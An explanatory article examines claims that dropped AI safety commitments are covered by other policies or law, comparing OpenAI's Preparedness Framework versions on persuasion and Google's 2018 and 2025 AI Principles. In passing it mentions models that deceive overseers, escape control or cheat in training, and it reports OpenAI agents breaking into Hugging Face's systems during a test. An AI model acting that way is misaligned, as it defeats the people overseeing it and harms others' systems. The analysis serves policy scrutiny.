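# Claims that a dropped AI safety commitment is now covered by other policies or law

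## What the claim says and what would make it true

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish safety promises, such as to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, to stop work if their safeguards fall behind, or to keep their products out of weapons and surveillance. The law did not require most of these promises when the companies made them, and a company can withdraw its own promise at any time. Since January 2024, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) have each withdrawn at least one.

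A company that drops an AI safety commitment is less likely to admit to leaving a gap than to make a coverage claim, which is a statement that another policy, framework or law still deals with the dropped commitment. That other policy, framework or law is the replacement. A clear example is in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an announcement about the document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company measures. OpenAI had until then measured persuasion, a model's power to change what people believe or do. It wrote that persuasion risks would now be "handled outside the Preparedness Framework", through its document on model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

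Such a claim may well be true. Companies reorganise their documents for ordinary reasons, and a rule can work just as well under a new title. But saying that a commitment is "handled" elsewhere can mean very different things. A test of what a model can do and a rule about what users may do can both be labelled "persuasion" and have very little else in common.

### What developers drop and what they offer instead

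Developers have dropped pledges, tracked risks, and use restrictions. A pledge is a promise about the company's own conduct, such as a promise to pause. A tracked risk is a danger the company commits to measuring in its models, with levels that trigger safeguards. A use restriction bans some use of the company's products, such as military use.

All of these are voluntary commitments, meaning promises that a company has no legal duty to make. OpenAI's first framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, presents its whole system of tracked risks as one more way of meeting voluntary commitments the company made in July 2023. Voluntary commitments still have effects. Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework, and describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California,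 New York and the European Union. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* notes that Google's staff could at least cite the company's old principles when they objected to a project.

Four kinds of replacement appear in these claims. The most common is a usage policy, the set of rules a developer imposes on its customers and users. OpenAI (2025) says its platform safety teams write these rules, monitor use, act against violators and pass what they learn to researchers. A related document is one on model behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which covers how the model should respond, while the usage policy covers what people may do with it.

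Another replacement is a newer safety framework, in which the company names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, and commits to having certain protections in place before releasing a model that crosses the threshold. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires those protections before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development for one with "Critical" capability.

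Developers also point to international law, mainly human rights law and international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), and to domestic regulation, meaning the statutes and codes of a state or the European Union.

The record starts with OpenAI's rewritten usage policy. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) compares the old and new wording. Google changed its AI principles a year later, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) from EPIC, a US privacy organisation.

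| Date | Developer | What it dropped | What it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | Use restriction: a ban on "military and warfare" uses | Usage policy: a general rule against harming people, with weapons as an example |
| 4 February 2025 | Google | Pledge and use restriction: no AI for weapons or for certain surveillance | New principles that refer to international law and human rights; product policies and terms that forbid illegal use |
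| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Tracked risk: persuasion | Model Spec, limits on campaigning and lobbying, misuse investigations |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Pledge: to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models | Newer framework, with published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic fits the pattern least well. It argued that one company cannot usefully hold back alone and offered new documents to make up for the dropped pause pledge, rather than claiming that an existing rule already served the same purpose. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does make the usual coverage claim for dangers short of catastrophe, which it assigns to the company's usage policy and research on societal impacts.

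### Six questions for a replacement

The following checklist is this reference's own device. No regulator uses it and no company has signed up to it.

1. Does it cover the same conduct? A replacement can be narrower or vaguer than the old rule, or it can share the old rule's subject and regulate something else.
2. Whom does it bind? A safety framework binds the developer, a usage policy binds customers, and international humanitarian law binds states and the parties to a conflict. Model-behaviour documents are less clear: in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) the company encourages businesses that build on its models to follow some of the principles, and does not require it.
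3. When does it act? Some rules apply before release, some while people are using the model, and some only after harm has occurred.
4. What follows a breach? For people who build custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform, Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, lists warnings, limits on sharing and exclusion from the company's store. If OpenAI breaches its own framework, the company investigates and decides on the corrective action itself.
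5. Who can see whether people keep to it? OpenAI undertakes to publish its test results for each tracked capability at major releases, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. Williams and Freund judge that Anthropic's new reports, for all the detail they promise, still rest largely on self-reporting.
6. Who can change it? Changing a statute takes a legislature, while a company can revise its policy in an afternoon. Anthropic issued three more versions of its framework within about three months of the February 2026 rewrite. In August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was rewriting its own framework again.

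If the replacement is at least as strong as the old commitment on all six questions, the coverage claim is true. Mixed results seem much more likely, in which case the important question is which parts of the commitment survived. The same six questions apply to the old commitment, which may have been weaker than people remember. Anthropic's pause pledge, for example, included an escape clause in case competitors did not adopt similar safeguards.

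### An invented example

Suppose a company has promised, "We test every model for X before release and hold it back above a threshold," where X is a harmful act that a model could help a person commit or could commit by itself. The company deletes this sentence. When reporters ask about the deletion, it says that X is still prohibited and points to the line "Users may not do X" in its usage policy.

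The new sentence doesn't replace the old one, though the claim sounds right because that assurance is accurate and both sentences mention X. The old sentence governed the company's testing and release of models, while the new one governs something users do. The new sentence sets no limit on how good at X a model may be, so the company can now release a model that excels at X without breaking any of its remaining rules.

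The usage policy also applies at a later stage than the old promise did. Suppose the next model would score 70 on the test, above the old threshold of 50. Under the old promise, the company finds this out in the laboratory, delays the release and works on safeguards. Under the usage policy, nobody runs the test, the company releases the model, and the rule first applies when a customer tries to do X.

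If a customer breaks the rule, the company may notice and close the account, but a determined customer may open another. A model that does X unprompted can also hurt people while every user obeys the rules. OpenAI's framework allows for this, since the company plans separate safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model (one that causes the harm by its own actions). A rule for users does nothing about the misaligned model. Under the old promise, by contrast, a company that released the model with a score of 70 would have broken its word, and employees or journalists who had the score could have said so.

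Outsiders also get less information. A company can publish a test score, and others can compare it from one model to the next. Violations of a usage policy are recorded in the company's logs, and a low count may mean few violations or poor detection. The last question is who can change the rule, and in both cases the company can. It could delete either sentence at will, as it just did with the commitment.

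The ban on the conduct remains, and in some ways it covers more than the test did, because it applies to older models, models below the threshold, and small harms. But dropping the test removed the measurement, the company's own duty, and any action before release.

The company can reasonably reply that a laboratory test may predict little about harm in the world, where the audience and the means of distribution matter as much as the model's skill, and that watching for actual misuse may catch more. OpenAI reasons in roughly this way about manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It expects monitoring after release to address many of these risks better than testing before release. If that is right, the company loses little by dropping the test. But a company that replies this way concedes that the test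 is gone and is now arguing about whether it was worth having. A rule that "users may not do X" also doesn't commit the company to monitor anything. The company could close much of the gap by promising to look for X, publish what it finds every quarter, and withdraw a model if X passes a stated rate. That would restore the measurement and the company's duty, though it would still come too late for the first victims.

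### Three statements that sound alike

A company that drops a commitment may be claiming that another document now covers the risk, that the risk no longer needs a commitment, or that the law already forbids the conduct. Each claim could be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that a risk has moved to another document is about texts, so readers can test it against dated copies. Besides applying the six questions, they can check when the replacement came into force. If it was already in force while the old commitment stood, the company removed one of two layers of protection rather than moving anything. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI supported its statement on persuasion with a link to a Model Spec dated 12 February 2025, two months earlier. Finding out whether anybody follows the texts also requires enforcement records and experiments in which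 researchers ask the models for what the texts forbid. When OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Experiments on what models can do and records of incidents are both evidence for or against the claim that a risk no longer needs a commitment. But a company may drop a risk from its list because the risk shrank or because the company raised its threshold for listing risks, and only the first is good news. Experiments can't settle which threshold is right. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a capability a Tracked Category only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new (out of reach with the tools of about 2021) and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe here means death or grave injury for thousands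 of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework counts risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident, and it lists harmful manipulation as a category.

Anthropic's version of this statement is that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if careless rivals carried on and set the pace, not that the danger is small. Testing this requires evidence about whether rivals have comparable safeguards and how far behind a pause would leave the developer that paused. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it described had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so its case rested on a forecast.

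Supporting the claim that "the law already forbids the conduct" takes legal analysis to show that a specific rule is in force, binds the company or its customer, and is enforced by some authority. If a company promised to stay out of something lawful, existing law cannot replace that promise. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, made this point about OpenAI's military ban, telling The Intercept that weapons development and warfare are lawful to various extents. A rule that amounts to "obey the law" therefore permits more than the ban did. Human Rights Watch agrees with Google's defenders that international human rights law already applies to AI, but draws the opposite conclusion, that voluntary guidelines cannot replace regulation and enforceable law. That criticism applies to Google's old principles as much as to the new ones.

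Companies sometimes make more than one of the three claims at once. In the paragraph on persuasion in its framework, OpenAI wrote that its Model Spec prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, that persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria, and that many of the challenges need solutions at a "systemic or societal level". The last remark falls short of claiming that the law already covers persuasion, since OpenAI also mentioned its support for state bills on labelling the origin of AI content, which it would have no reason to support if existing law were enough. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that persuasion might now be a matter either for society and regulators or for OpenAI's own guidelines and usage restrictions. Each claim has to be checked separately, because a ban in the Model Spec is no evidence about how persuasive the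 models are, and a low measured risk wouldn't show that any rule is in force.

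## Comparing the texts: OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category in version 1 of its Preparedness Framework, published on 18 December 2023, and removed it in version 2, published on 15 April 2025. Both versions are public, so readers can compare what OpenAI promised to do about persuasive models before and after the removal.

### Persuasion in version 1

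Version 1, from 2023, had four tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy (a model's ability to carry out long tasks and keep itself running without human help). OpenAI described the list as a "minimal set" of tripwires for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals".

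OpenAI defined a model's persuasive ability by the strongest human persuasion it could match. OpenAI reasoned that strong human persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of work, such as talking to voters one at a time or producing a polished podcast, while a model can produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model can match | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
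|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable paper, or a conversation with a random person | Like hiring a huge, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Nothing human: it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

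The category also took in tests of deception and of social engineering (tricking people into handing over access or information).

OpenAI called all its thresholds speculative, and the upper persuasion levels do look speculative. Researchers can compare a model's writing with an op-ed by showing both to readers and asking what they believe afterwards. It is much harder to think of an experiment that would show a model is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", a phrase OpenAI left undefined.

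OpenAI (2023) committed to release a model only if its score after safeguards was Medium or lower, and to develop a model further only if that score was High or lower. A score above the limit in any one category was enough to block release or further development. OpenAI also promised to test each model in its most dangerous known form, without safeguards and with extra training for the misuse in question. It would repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled, and independent auditors would check the results.

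OpenAI published findings under this system for six releases, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that OpenAI rated o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, Medium for persuasion and released it. If OpenAI followed its own release rule, none of the other models scored above Medium after safeguards. So OpenAI dropped the category before any model it had released had crossed a persuasion threshold that would have restricted the company.

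### The five criteria in version 2

OpenAI did not say which of version 2's five criteria persuasion fails. It wrote that the framework is for risks meeting "a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Readers have to apply the criteria themselves, and the results vary by criterion.

A risk is *plausible* if someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm. For persuasion, a model would change what a population believes, and the population would then do something that kills thousands. This is conceivable, but OpenAI never wrote down such a path. Even in version 1, it gave only reasons involving elections, secrets and the control of states.

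A risk is *measurable* if there are tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Persuasion probably meets this criterion least well. OpenAI had been publishing persuasion ratings, so it could evidently measure something, but it is unclear whether a shift in readers' opinions tracks the potential for mass harm.

The *severe* test covers only thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model that could decide a national election would not meet it unless casualties or losses on that scale followed. The definition in version 1 was similar, with the same dollar figure and "many individuals" in place of "thousands of people", so a change in definition is unlikely to explain the removal of persuasion. It is more likely that OpenAI's concern about persuasion had always been about democracy, which neither definition covers, and that the company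 applied its definition more strictly in 2025.

Persuasion fits the *net new* test well, because an old kind of harm still counts as new if it wasn't possible before "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI's original concern was that persuasion would become almost free.

Last, the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning people feel it immediately or have no feasible way to repair it. OpenAI presumably thinks a misled public can learn the truth later, which is often true.

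OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk seem to leave a good deal to judgement. OpenAI justified tracking AI self-improvement by the danger of a "hard-to-track" acceleration in AI capabilities with "hard-to-predict" harmful consequences. If that danger can count as measurable and severe, it isn't obvious that persuasion can't. OpenAI did not compare the two, though there may be a good reason to treat them differently. For example, it can directly observe how much a model speeds up its own researchers.

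OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risk in the same revision, but treated it differently from persuasion. It said that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that anyone building a bomb faces physical barriers such as obtaining fissile material. It moved the risk into a new group, the Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria for tracking but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm". For these, OpenAI promised to keep developing threat models (accounts of who could do what harm, and how), work on better tests, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, periodically reviews each category and considers whether to change the framework.

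OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category. The company says it still studies the persuasive capabilities of its models, and it may well do so, but it has no commitment under the framework to report on that research or put the results before the panel. Making persuasion a Research Category would have added little burden, because the category carries no release threshold of its own. Persuasion also seems to fit the description at least as well as nuclear risk does, given that OpenAI had working tests for persuasion and could not fully study nuclear weapons.

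Version 2 keeps parts of the old persuasion category under other names. The Research Category on long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering where a model needs it to carry out something like a cyberattack. The one on undermining safeguards includes a model deceiving the people or systems that oversee it. Version 2 does not cover the central case from 2023, a model that changes the minds of large numbers of ordinary people.

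### A model that scores High, under each version

Suppose OpenAI trains a model and finds that it is as persuasive as the country-wide change agent of the High level. (How OpenAI would establish this is a fair question, but leave it aside.)

Under version 1, the finding comes from a test that OpenAI has promised to run. With a High score, OpenAI must already have tightened its security to prevent theft of the model, and it cannot release the model yet. It might train the model to refuse requests for propaganda, or offer it only to trusted customers, and then test it again. If the score is now Medium, the responsible staff report to the Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI may keep training the model throughout, because version 1 restricts development only at Critical.

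That gate was weaker than it sounds, because a model trained to refuse may score low on the second test even if a determined user can still get round its refusals. In version 2, OpenAI called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach".

Version 2 does not require the persuasion test. If OpenAI's researchers made the same discovery anyway in their continuing studies, it would have no rating, because High and Critical are levels within the Tracked Categories, which no longer include persuasion. No safeguard would depend on it. If the tests on biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement found no problem, the framework would give OpenAI no reason to delay the release.

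The replacements apply once people start using the model. OpenAI prohibits using its products to manipulate political views and restricts their use for campaigning and lobbying. Its investigators also look for influence operations, which are organised and usually covert attempts to sway a public. A consultancy that openly runs a campaign on the model breaks the rules, and OpenAI can cut it off. A government that spreads the same work over hundreds of small accounts may go unnoticed for some time. A firm that uses the model to talk pensioners into bad investments is not engaged in politics, so OpenAI would have to rely on a rule other than the replacements it named. Version 1's persuasion category was not limited to politics, and OpenAI's examples included scams and marketing.

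| | Version 1 | Version 2 and the named replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Same conduct? | The model's power to persuade, on any subject | Political manipulation, campaigning, lobbying and influence operations |
| Whom does it bind? | OpenAI | Mostly customers and users; the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave |
| When does it act? | During training and before release | Mostly after release |
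| What follows a breach? | OpenAI has broken a published rule; its board can reverse the decision | OpenAI can end the customer's access; the model stays on sale |
| Who can see? | Readers of the published ratings, and the auditors OpenAI promised | OpenAI, and the public when OpenAI reports on misuse |
| Who can change it? | OpenAI, through the framework's amendment procedure | OpenAI, outside that procedure |

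The last row matters because version 1 required OpenAI staff who proposed an amendment to send the Safety Advisory Group a summary of the evidence for and against it. They may have done so when they removed persuasion. But the public explanation consists of a paragraph in version 2, an entry in its change log and a line in the announcement, and OpenAI cited no persuasion test result in any of them.

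### How much the old duty was worth

A sceptic could say that OpenAI was always free to ignore the promises in the left-hand column. Coggins and colleagues come close to this position in their study of version 2. They examined which risks OpenAI commits to evaluate, and how firmly.

They used the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 types, to check which types OpenAI prioritised. To assess how firm the policy's provisions were, they borrowed a method from the study of designed objects. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving and a locked door refuses entry. Applied to a policy, the method asks whether the text *allows*, *encourages*, *discourages*, *requests*, *demands* or *refuses* an action. They classified the provisions for OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee in these terms.

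Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI requests some evaluation for only three of the catalogue's 24 risk types and demands it for none. The types closest to persuasion, "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" and "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", were both rated *allows*, the weakest result. The catalogue includes persuasion in its definition of general dangerous capabilities, one of the three partly covered types, but OpenAI requests evaluation only of self-improvement there. They also stress that the chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without it. They conclude that version 2 of the framework does not guarantee any risk mitigation.

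Much of this is also true of version 1. Version 1 has the same sentence denying the Safety Advisory Group the power to "filibuster", so the chief executive could bypass the group in 2023 as well. The finding that OpenAI demands nothing depends on the framework being only a PDF file, which would be true of any voluntary policy. Coggins and colleagues also object that OpenAI encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities "for severe harm". Version 1 allowed the release of Medium models too, and Medium on persuasion meant the skill of an op-ed writer, so "severe harm" is too strong for that category. They say that the chief executive co-leads the board committee meant to oversee him, but they cite the announcement of the committee's formation, which shows only who led it at the start.

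On the scale that Coggins and colleagues use, OpenAI *requested* persuasion tests of itself in version 1 and only *allows* them in version 2. This is a smaller loss than the removal of a binding duty, but it is still a loss, because people inside and outside the company could point to a published request if OpenAI skipped the tests.

Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed one company's document, for three groups of decision-makers, without examining the law and politics around it. They also studied a text, and companies do things that their policies allow but do not require. The paper lists thirteen kinds of evaluation that OpenAI ran on o3 and o4-mini, models it released around the time of version 2. Many were on subjects that the framework does not prioritise, such as hallucination (confident invention of facts) and bias. The list includes deception but not persuasion. It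 may be incomplete, but it gives some indication of what happened to persuasion testing once OpenAI no longer required it.

### OpenAI's case for moving persuasion

OpenAI made its argument in a few sentences, and it deserves a longer statement than the company gave it.

A developer cannot block persuasion as a separate skill, because a model that explains things clearly, anticipates objections and adapts to its listener will persuade well, and people want those abilities. Ordinary users lose almost nothing when a model refuses to help make a nerve agent, but a model that refused to write persuasively would fail charities, lawyers, students and job applicants. Tests before release also can't show who will send a persuasive text or to whom, so OpenAI expects to catch more misuse by monitoring how people use its models.

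A second part of the argument concerns other companies. A voter who sees a fabricated video doesn't know whose model produced it, and a propagandist whom OpenAI turns away can go to a competitor. This is the best reading of OpenAI's appeal to society-wide solutions. It cites the state bills it supports and its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where media came from. OpenAI also says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms. Trying to cover every harm in one framework might mean handling none of them well.

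These are good reasons to think that a release threshold borrowed from biological weapons fits persuasion badly. They are weaker reasons for removing persuasion from the framework, which already includes more or less the measures OpenAI named for persuasion. An appendix on safeguards lists monitoring of usage patterns, human investigation, bans for customers who break OpenAI's usage policies, and a Model Spec written to rule out paths to harm.

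The remaining Tracked Categories don't all work the same way. According to the ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology and chemistry triggers security controls, plus protection against misuse before outside release. In cybersecurity, it probably also triggers safeguards against a misaligned model when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company, while in self-improvement it triggers only security controls. OpenAI could have written a persuasion entry that relied on monitoring and investigation without blocking any release.

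For each safeguard under the framework, OpenAI undertakes to identify a way to measure how well it works and a level it has to reach. One example it gives is having testers try to open a certain number of accounts without being detected. If the framework still covered persuasion, OpenAI would have to set a standard for catching influence operations and check whether it met that standard. It now carries out the same investigations without a stated standard.

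The argument about society also has a gap. Provenance records can help someone tell whether a photograph is real, but they don't help a person who knows she is talking to a chatbot and finds it convincing. Version 1 explicitly covered "interactive" content, and a model's advantage over a leaflet is likely to be greatest in conversation.

### The objections

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes long analyses of AI companies' safety policies, gave the most detailed criticism shortly after the change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he accepts that society and other teams at OpenAI should deal with persuasion at the Medium level, but not at higher levels. He argues that no public response could cope with a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest, even with advance warning. He also doubts that it is acceptable for OpenAI to pass the problem on at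 the High level.

He also thinks the only technical ground for excluding persuasion is the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's wording points more towards severity, but his argument against the requirement is interesting either way. He says the harm looks reversible but isn't in practice, because people can repair the effects of persuasion only if they want to, and a sufficiently persuasive model could stop them wanting to. It could even convince its users that it was not especially persuasive.

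Nobody has shown a model with this ability, and OpenAI had placed o1 two levels below it, but that is not a good reason to leave the risk out. OpenAI wrote the framework for models more capable than those it had, and it set Critical thresholds for biology and cybersecurity while stating that it had no model at that level. The more serious doubt is whether persuasion scales in the way Mowshowitz assumes. People's resistance may limit what any speaker can achieve, in which case the Critical level describes something impossible. Measuring persuasion from one model to the next would test this, and Mowshowitz also argues that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. He connects this argument with another deletion. In version 1 OpenAI promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody had yet thought of, and he reads version 2 as a promise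 only to revise the framework once such dangers are known.

Shyam Krishna told Fortune that persuasion might become a matter for society and regulators or for OpenAI's own guidelines. His remark is more a description than an objection, but it exposes an ambiguity about who would handle the risk. OpenAI can enforce its own guidelines whenever it wants, but it can only lobby for a law. The more it relies on society to handle persuasion, the less it is claiming that the risk is already covered.

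Mowshowitz noted in 2025 that the other laboratories' frameworks had no persuasion category, so OpenAI's removal of its own brought it into line with them. Google DeepMind has since added harmful manipulation to its framework. This is decent evidence that a developer can include the risk in such a framework. It is not evidence that the risk meets OpenAI's five criteria, which OpenAI wrote itself, partly based on Meta's approach, and it does not prove that anyone's tests can distinguish a dangerous model from one that is merely eloquent.

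OpenAI's own practice is more direct evidence against it. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation, so the company does have a framework that can include this risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework at least partly because it set a much higher bar there than in the Frontier Governance Framework.

### The rewrite announced in 2026

OpenAI has since promised another revision, for reasons unrelated to persuasion. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. In August, the company said an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023.

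OpenAI's plans cover security at length but don't mention persuasion. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company says it needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and bases it on monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security measures. All of its examples concern models that might attack systems, escape control or cheat in training. When OpenAI explained in August why it had created the framework in 2023, it mentioned biological, chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities but left out persuasion, which had been a category alongside them. A spokesperson named the same areas in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

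The Astra episode also shows what tracked status does in practice. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It then required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools, required its strictest security for all work involving the model, and announced the finding publicly. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they met the new standard. A comparable finding about persuasion would trigger none of these steps.

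But the episode also shows the limits of tracked status. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level, and the framework it linked to was still the April 2025 version.

No new version of the framework seems to have appeared by early November 2026. On 5 November OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical for cybersecurity under its existing scale, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The three Tracked Categories remain biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and OpenAI has given no sign that it plans to restore persuasion. Press reports that still name persuasion among the tracked risks are describing version 1.

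## Comparing the texts: Google's AI Principles before and after February 2025

Google wrote its AI Principles after staff protested against its work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and Digital Trends reported more than 4,000 signatures. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that dozens of workers resigned the following month. Google then said it would not renew the contract, and about a week later, on 7 June, Pichai published the principles, according to the news report *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*.

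Pichai's announcement for Google set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI application that the company would not "design or deploy". He called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions. He also said Google would continue to work with the military in areas including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue, so the company had not promised to avoid military work altogether.

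### The four refusals and what became of them

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced this text with three principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The new version does not list applications that Google will not pursue. The table sets each item on the 2018 list beside the nearest wording in Google's *Our AI Principles*.

| What Google refused in 2018 | Nearest wording in 2025 | What changed |
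|---|---|---|
| Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks | Google develops and deploys AI "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" | The weighing test survives, without the refusal |
| Weapons, and other technologies with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly helping to injure them | None | Removed |
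| Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | None | Removed |
| Technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | "Appropriate" human oversight, due diligence and feedback, meant to align with the same principles of law and rights, and also with users' goals and social responsibility | A refusal became an aim |

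The weighing test limits a company much less than a refusal does, because the company itself judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Google could conclude that the benefits of a missile guidance system substantially outweigh its risks, and plenty of people would agree.

The change to the international-law item is easier to miss because both versions use the same phrase about principles of international law and human rights. In 2018 Google promised not to build technology whose purpose contravened those principles, while in 2025 it promised procedures meant to align with them, among other things. A critic had to identify a product and its purpose to show a breach of the old promise. Showing a breach of the new one would require evidence that Google's oversight or due diligence was not "appropriate", and most of that evidence is inside the company. Google also doesn't rank the three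 things it wants to align with, and user goals can conflict with human rights, for example when the user is a security service that wants to identify everyone at a demonstration.

The new wording is wider in one respect, because oversight and due diligence can apply to general-purpose models. Very few products have an unlawful purpose, and a general-purpose model has no particular purpose, so Google could have sold one to almost anybody in 2018 without breaking the international-law item. Companies are also expected to carry out due diligence under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. If Google published how it carries out these checks and which projects it has turned down as a result, the new sentence could be more useful than the old one.

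### Whether the old list went further than the law

The best argument that Google dropped something real is that its 2018 list ruled out weapons and certain surveillance separately from technologies that contravene international law. If Google had thought the law was enough, it could have written only the international-law item, so it presumably wanted to rule out some things that the law allows. In 2025 it deleted the items on weapons and surveillance but kept a reference to the law. The law therefore can't replace those items, because it was already on the list when Google decided it needed them.

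The weapons item may have been redundant, since people who draft rules often repeat themselves. A lease that forbids "drug dealing or any other illegal activity" doesn't imply that drug dealing is legal. Google's staff were angry about a weapons project, so the company may have listed weapons separately to reassure them, even if it thought the international-law item already covered the cases that mattered. If so, Google only tidied up its text in 2025.

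For weapons, the reply fails. Google refused weapons without any condition about legality. Armed forces buy missiles lawfully, and the principal purpose of a missile is to injure people, so the refusal covered lawful weapons whatever its authors had in mind. Pichai's own explanation was equally unconditional: "we are not developing AI for use in weapons". (How much international law forbids is a separate question, which depends on the weapon and how an army uses it.)

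The reply is much stronger for surveillance. Google refused only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and most surveillance of that kind probably contravenes human rights principles as well. The surveillance item may still have covered slightly more, since "norms" could include standards that are not law. It also depended on how a technology gathers or uses information, while the international-law item depended on the technology's purpose. If Google had built a camera network for traffic control and a government had used it to follow dissidents, the network might have violated the surveillance item but not the international-law item. But these are marginal cases, and the loss is small compared with the loss of the weapons item.

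This argument about wording doesn't prove that Google would have kept to the weapons item under pressure. The phrase "principal purpose" left room for dispute, as Project Maven illustrates. Kelleher described the project as analysing drone footage, in which case Google could have said that its principal purpose was analysis. An AFP report, Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), described it as research into helping weapons systems identify targets, in which case the item would seem to apply. Google also left itself room to change the list, writing under the four refusals in a later edition of the old text, Google's *AI Principles*, that "this list may evolve".

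The main change in the 2025 principles is that they allow Google to build AI specifically for lawful weapons. Suppose a defence ministry asks Google for a custom model that picks out people in drone video so that pilots can strike them, and for an ordinary subscription to a general-purpose model, which its staff will use to summarise intelligence reports. Under the 2018 principles, Google had to refuse the custom model, even for a lawful war. It could probably have sold the subscription, because the general-purpose model's principal purpose isn't to injure anyone. Under the 2025 principles, Google can accept both requests if they pass its checks and it judges that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The 2018 principles never clearly prohibited selling general tools to armed forces, which may turn out to be the larger business.

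### Google's reasons

Google gave its reasons in a post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president. Hassabis was an unexpected person to announce the change because, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, he said in 2015 that the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google ruled out military or surveillance uses of its technology.

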